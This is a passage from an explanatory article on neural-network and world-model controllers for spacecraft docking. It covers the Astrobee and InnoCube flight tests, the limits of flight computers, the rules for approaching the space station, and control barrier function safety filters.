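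Conventional planning software completes the form but may not overwrite anything the operator specified. It works from a map of five regions around the target and 13 types of maneuver that connect them, which allow 49,350 plans of two or three steps. The software discards plans that contradict the command or seem unlikely to work, ranks the rest by the operator's priorities and passes the best one to an optimizer.

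The strongest language models filled in the form exactly right for 98% of commands. A much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, did so for 75%, which rose to 88% when a checking program sent faulty answers back for revision. These figures measure how well the models interpreted commands, not how well a spacecraft flew. The 300 test commands came from templates, and real operators' commands may be less predictable.

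A misread command can still produce a flyable path to the wrong place. It could also weaken a safety limit, because the form includes the size of the zone that the spacecraft must stay out of, and the optimizer would enforce that size even if it were wrong. An operator would need to check the completed form before the spacecraft moved, which is easier than checking the inside of a neural network.

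SAGES and OrbitTAMP plan hours of movement around a target while staying tens of meters away, whereas OWM covers the last few minutes before docking. The two kinds of system could therefore work together. OWM's planner can't look far enough ahead to route a capsule around the station's modules, but an optimizer with a map of the station could. It could then hand control to OWM once the capsule was in front of the port with a clear path to it.

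## What would be needed before a flight

Neural networks have already steered small craft, some inside the station and others in their own orbits. Their developers had to deal with hardware that behaved differently from the simulator, slow onboard computers and the risk that the network would fail in flight. The same problems would arise when using OWM on a much heavier vehicle.

### Seven minutes inside the station

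Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 cm wide, that flies around the International Space Station's cabins on electric fans. On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced its standard controller with a neural network. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test lasted about seven minutes. The robot left its dock, turned 20° and back, moved half a meter and tried to dock again.

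The team trained the network in simulation with PPO, the algorithm also used to train the rival controller in the Stanford trials. The network received the robot's velocity, rotation rate and distance from its goal, and chose forces and torques. It earned points for getting close to the goal and lost points for moving fast. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes training 10,000 simulated robots at once on a task with 22 levels of difficulty. The first level had one fixed goal half a meter away, and later levels varied the goal's position and direction and the robot's mass. In simulation, the policy reached about 92% of its goals, compared with 10% for one trained without the levels.

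Astrobee had to stop within 10 cm of its goal and 20° of the correct attitude. The Stanford simulator's docking conditions allow the same position error but only 5° of attitude error. When it undocked in flight, Astrobee stopped short of the half-meter mark but within the 10 cm tolerance. The team also simulated the same maneuver with the standard controller, which was more accurate.

The first attempt to re-dock failed. Chapin and colleagues suspect that Astrobee's estimate of its position was wrong, but they don't have the data to confirm this. When the position error passed a preset limit, the onboard software switched back to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded. Winget (2025) nevertheless writes in the laboratory's press release, *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space*, that the algorithms performed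 flawlessly on their first attempt.

### Turning a small satellite

Five months later, in a project called LeLaR, the University of Würzburg used a neural network to turn InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite. The network controlled three reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, on 30 October 2025. The satellite turned by about 149° and settled after 114 seconds. For the remaining 276 seconds of the test, it stayed within 1° of its target on each axis.

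That accuracy is relative to the satellite's own estimate of its attitude, which came only from its gyroscopes. An uncorrected gyroscope error of 0.01° per second would have turned the satellite almost 3° off target during those 276 seconds without showing up in the results. The test therefore shows that the network could steer toward the attitude it was given, but not how accurately the satellite pointed in space.

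The team trained the network with a version of PPO. The first round lasted 500 million one-second steps, or nearly 16 years of simulated flight. The team used domain randomization, which means they varied the simulated satellite from flight to flight. For example, they changed its resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis. They also measured the errors of real sensors in a vacuum chamber and made those errors 20% larger in the simulator. A network that can handle all these variations is more likely to handle the real satellite, whose exact properties nobody knows.

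The real wheels also had faults that the simulator didn't include. A wheel could take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, and wheels sometimes didn't respond to commands near zero speed. In December, a retrained version of the network made the same 120° turn six times. It took 69 seconds on average to settle, compared with 37 seconds in simulation, but it reached the 1° target every time. It could recover from the faults because it computed new commands from the latest readings every second.

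InnoCube's standard controller reached the 1° target in only three of seven similar turns. This is weak evidence that the network was better, because engineers had designed the standard controller for much looser requirements and did not retune it for the test.

A separate program, the Safety Cage, compared the wheel speeds, rotation rates and other readings with fixed limits. If the satellite had turned faster than 20° per second, for instance, the program would have switched off the network and stopped sending commands to the wheels. The program never had to intervene. The team also limited later experiments to 15 minutes.

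*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports a third flight, on a satellite about the size of a shoebox. A network chose where the satellite should point, and the satellite's existing control system turned it. The network had to aim a sensor in a set direction while keeping it at least 45° from the Sun. When the Sun approached that direction, the network turned the sensor away, as it had in simulation.

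They prepared in stages, running thousands of tests in a simple simulator, then ten with the flight processor connected to a more detailed simulator, and eight with the attitude control hardware added. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated its commands and showed that the network sent new commands before the satellite had settled from the last ones.

### Why docking is harder

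Hobbs and colleagues point out that turning a satellite is simpler than moving it, because a controller manages three directions of motion instead of six. Turning is also safer to test, because a satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or radio contact but doesn't run into anything. InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling, so it can safely switch off its controller and wait.

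A capsule near the station can't do that. If it is 20 m from a module and approaching at half a meter per second, it will hit the module 40 seconds after its thrusters stop. To be safe, it has to brake or steer away, and both require working sensors and thrusters.

Astrobee is a closer comparison because it also moved and docked. But the simulated capsule has about 1,300 times Astrobee's mass of about 9 kg, so at the same speed it would hit with about 1,300 times the energy. Astrobee's standard controller could also take over and hold the robot still. OWM's planner would need a similar backup, and engineers would have to show that the backup could save the capsule from any state in which it might take over.

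### What the simulator leaves out

The simulated capsule always has a mass of 12,000 kg, but a real capsule's mass depends on its cargo and falls as it burns fuel. If the real capsule were 10% heavier than the simulated one, full braking from half a meter per second would take 1.03 m instead of 0.94 m. That 9 cm difference is almost as large as the 10 cm docking tolerance.

OWM could in principle detect the extra mass. Its attention covers the last 1.6 seconds, and in that time full thrust would change the heavier capsule's speed by 1.9 cm/s less than expected, about ten times the cooperative sensor's velocity error. But OWM can learn to use this difference only if the mass varies in its training flights, as it did for Astrobee.

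The simulated thrusters respond at once and deliver exactly the force the planner commands. Real thrusters have a minimum firing time, so they can't produce very small pushes. Countering the tide 100 m above the station takes about 4.5 newtons. To average that force over one simulator step, a single 400-newton thruster would have to fire for about half a millisecond, which is probably too short for a real valve. A real control system would fire it for longer and less often, and OWM would have to learn the resulting jerkier motion. The team could add pulses, delays and failed thrusters to the simulator, then retrain OWM in about a day.

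The lack of noise in the camera images is harder to fix. The flown controllers offer little guidance because none of them received camera images as input. On Astrobee, conventional software calculated the robot's position from camera images and passed the resulting numbers to the network.

One way to test with real cameras is to mount models of two spacecraft on robotic arms that reproduce a simulated approach. Hobbs and colleagues show such a laboratory in California. They skipped this stage for their own satellite because its network did not process sensor images, but it would be one of the most important stages for OWM. A scaled-down approach also exposes the controller to large disturbances, because the arms never follow their commands perfectly and an error of centimeters can represent meters in space.

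OWM could also learn from recordings of real dockings flown by other controllers. It would still need the simulated flights, because the recordings contain almost no collisions or wild maneuvers.

### Computers in space

For the planner to produce a new plan every 0.4 seconds, OWM must predict about 20,000 steps a second. By a common rule of thumb, a network like this performs about two operations per parameter for each token. With 6.4 million parameters and, say, ten tokens per moment, planning would take up to 2.6 trillion operations a second. This estimate is very rough because the paper does not give the number of tokens and some parameters aren't used at every step.

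InnoCube's processor runs at 40 MHz and took 38 milliseconds to run a network that fits in a 105-kilobyte file. This was fast enough because the controller needed only one command per second. OWM's parameters alone would take up about 26 megabytes, a hundred times the processor's memory. Even if the processor completed one operation per cycle, it would need more than seven hours to produce one OWM plan.

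Larger spacecraft have faster computers, but these are still far too slow. Chapin and colleagues give the example of a US mission to repair satellites in high orbit. Its flight computer has five boards running at 800 MHz. At one operation per cycle, the five boards together would need more than four minutes to compute each plan.

Graphics processors could make OWM fast enough for flight. According to *Learning in Orbit* (2026), the company Starcloud trained a small language model in orbit in 2025 on an H100, the type of chip that trained OWM. But Starcloud's satellite is an orbital data center, while a capsule has to share its power and cooling among many other systems. The compact rendezvous kit in *Testing RPO kit with Ten One*, from Stanford's Space Rendezvous Laboratory, is a more relevant example. It has two cameras and an Nvidia graphics processor. A small processor like this might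 be fast enough for OWM, but Eddy and colleagues give no timing on flight hardware.

Engineers would have to measure how long the slowest plans take, as well as the typical ones, because a real capsule keeps moving while the planner works. A simulator can pause. If a plan arrives one second late, a capsule approaching at half a meter per second is half a meter closer than the planner assumed. Engineers would also have to prepare a safe command for when a plan doesn't arrive in time. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) makes the related point that processor tests and flight tests establish different things. Showing that a processor is fast enough doesn't show that the plans are good.

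The team could also reduce the planner's computation by testing 32 flights instead of 128, or by predicting in longer steps. Either change might make the capsule fly worse, so the team would have to repeat the docking trials with the modified planner.

### Rules for approaching the station

The station's partners have divided the space around it into zones. The outer one, the approach ellipsoid, is about 4 km long and 2 km across. According to slides from NASA, it dates from the mid-1990s, when Europe and Japan proposed building their own supply ships. Each partner can design its own route, but all use the ellipsoid as the boundary for judging safety. According to the slides, the main risk is collision, and the main measurements are distance and closing speed.

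Before a ship gets permission to enter the ellipsoid, it must follow a path that would keep it outside for at least a day if its engines failed. The ellipsoid contains a keep-out sphere with a radius of 200 m, where a ship must stay within a corridor that leads to its port.

A ship also stops at agreed hold points, where ground controllers check its systems before letting it continue. Dragon, for example, has one about 20 m from the port. The ship must be able to hold its position at each hold point and retreat at any time during the approach.

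The Stanford trials tested a different task, because the simulator can start a flight in any direction from the station. Arora and colleagues trained their refueling craft to stay in a cone-shaped corridor that extends 30° to each side of its center line. If OWM's starting directions are spread evenly, only about 7% of its flights would begin inside a corridor that wide. A real ship would not be allowed to start its final approach from most positions outside the corridor.

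A real approach would start from an easier position than the trials did, because the capsule would be at a hold point in front of the port, with no modules in the way. The planner could also treat a hold point as its goal. Eddy and colleagues could repeat the trials from hold points and count any departure from the corridor as a failure. This would show how many of the planner's collisions were due to where it started.

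The rules on faults would be harder to meet. For hazards that could destroy the station or kill its crew, NASA generally requires a design that stays safe after any two failures. The Cygnus supply ship met such requirements with sensors that could tolerate two faults and an escape path for every point in its approach. OWM has one camera, one network and no escape path. Three computers would protect it if one broke, but if all three ran the same network, they would all make the same mistake in an unfamiliar scene, so the backup has to work differently from OWM.

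### A filter between the planner and the thrusters

A separate program can check each command before it reaches the thrusters. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between programs that switch to another controller, as Astrobee's did, and filters that change an unsafe command as little as possible. With a filter, the spacecraft can often continue its approach after a small correction.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which gives every state of the capsule a number. The number is positive if the state is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The filter allows only thrusts for which

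h′ ≥ −α·h

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Closer in, it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A capsule that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

Suppose a capsule is heading straight for a module at distance d and speed v. Assume that it can brake at b = 0.1 m/s², which it can still do if one of its four braking thrusters fails. It needs v²/2b meters to stop, so the distance left over after a full stop is

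h = d − v²/2b

If the capsule brakes at a rate u, the distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed falls at the rate u. This gives

h′ = −v + v·u/b

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives the least braking that the filter allows:

u ≥ b·(1 − α·h/v)

For a capsule moving at 1 m/s, with α = 0.2 per second, the results are:

| Distance to the module | Distance left after a full stop | What the filter requires |
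|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 10 m | No braking; the capsule may speed up with up to 1,200 newtons |
| 10 m | 5 m | No braking, but the capsule may not speed up |
| 7 m | 2 m | At least 720 newtons of braking |
| 5 m | 0 m | 1,200 newtons of braking |

At 7 m, OWM's planner might let the capsule coast, because it looks only 3.2 seconds ahead and the collision would happen later than that. The filter would replace that command with 720 newtons of braking. At 10 m or more, the filter would let the capsule coast.

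This version would never let the capsule touch anything, including the port. To allow docking at a chosen contact speed c, engineers can replace v² with v² − c² in the formula for h, but only for the area right in front of the port. The braking rule stays the same.

A full filter would need a condition for every nearby part of the station and for the sides of the corridor. At each step, it would find the thrust closest to the planner's that meets all the conditions, which takes far less computing than running OWM. But in a narrow gap between modules, there may be no thrust that meets them all. Engineers would have to either prove that the capsule can't get into that situation or give it another way out.

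The filter's guarantee also depends on accurate measurements. At 1 m/s, a 3 cm/s error in measured speed, typical of the non-cooperative setting, changes the stopping distance by 30 cm. Engineers can add a margin for errors of known size, but not for sudden failures of a vision system. The filter should therefore have its own sensors, such as a laser rangefinder.

Eddy and colleagues cite an earlier study of control barrier functions for docking, but they flew the planner without a safety filter and leave safety-aware planning to future work. A filter could prevent many of the collisions that ended almost half of the planner's flights. It wouldn't necessarily raise the success rate, because a capsule that stops in front of a module still hasn't reached the port, though it can back away and try again.

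### Safer first jobs

The safest way to start would be to run OWM during real dockings without connecting it to the thrusters, so its mistakes couldn't affect the docking. It could predict each camera image and motion reading while the existing software flew the ship. Engineers would learn how accurate the predictions are with real cameras and how often the anomaly monitor raises false alarms. The computer running OWM wouldn't have to be on board, since engineers could run the same test on the ground with recorded data.

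OWM could then provide suggestions to an existing controller. On 13 February 2025, three months before the Naval Research Laboratory's test, another Stanford team used a neural network this way on Astrobee. In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) trained the network on about 13,000 paths that a conventional optimizer had calculated. In flight, the network generated paths for the optimizer to correct, as the Autonomous Rendezvous Transformer does.

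With the network's help, the optimizer needed 60% fewer rounds of calculation for paths with turns, and 50% fewer when the obstacles resembled those in the training data. Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025) adds that Astrobee flew 18 routes over four hours, each once with the network and once without. The obstacles existed only in software, so Astrobee couldn't hit them, and operators could stop any run.

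Inspection would be a reasonable first mission for OWM to control the thrusters, because the spacecraft never has to touch its target. GeekWire describes the Remora mission, in which software from the company Starfish flew a satellite to about 1,200 m from another spacecraft, took pictures and withdrew, all without commands from operators. From that distance, a satellite drifting straight toward its target at half a meter per second would take about 40 minutes to reach it, which leaves operators time to step in.

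OWM would need new training for such a mission, since none of its flights went farther than 750 m from the station. It would also need a camera with a narrower view. From 1,200 m, a structure 100 m wide would span only about 25 pixels in the images it uses now, and a small satellite would be less than one pixel wide.
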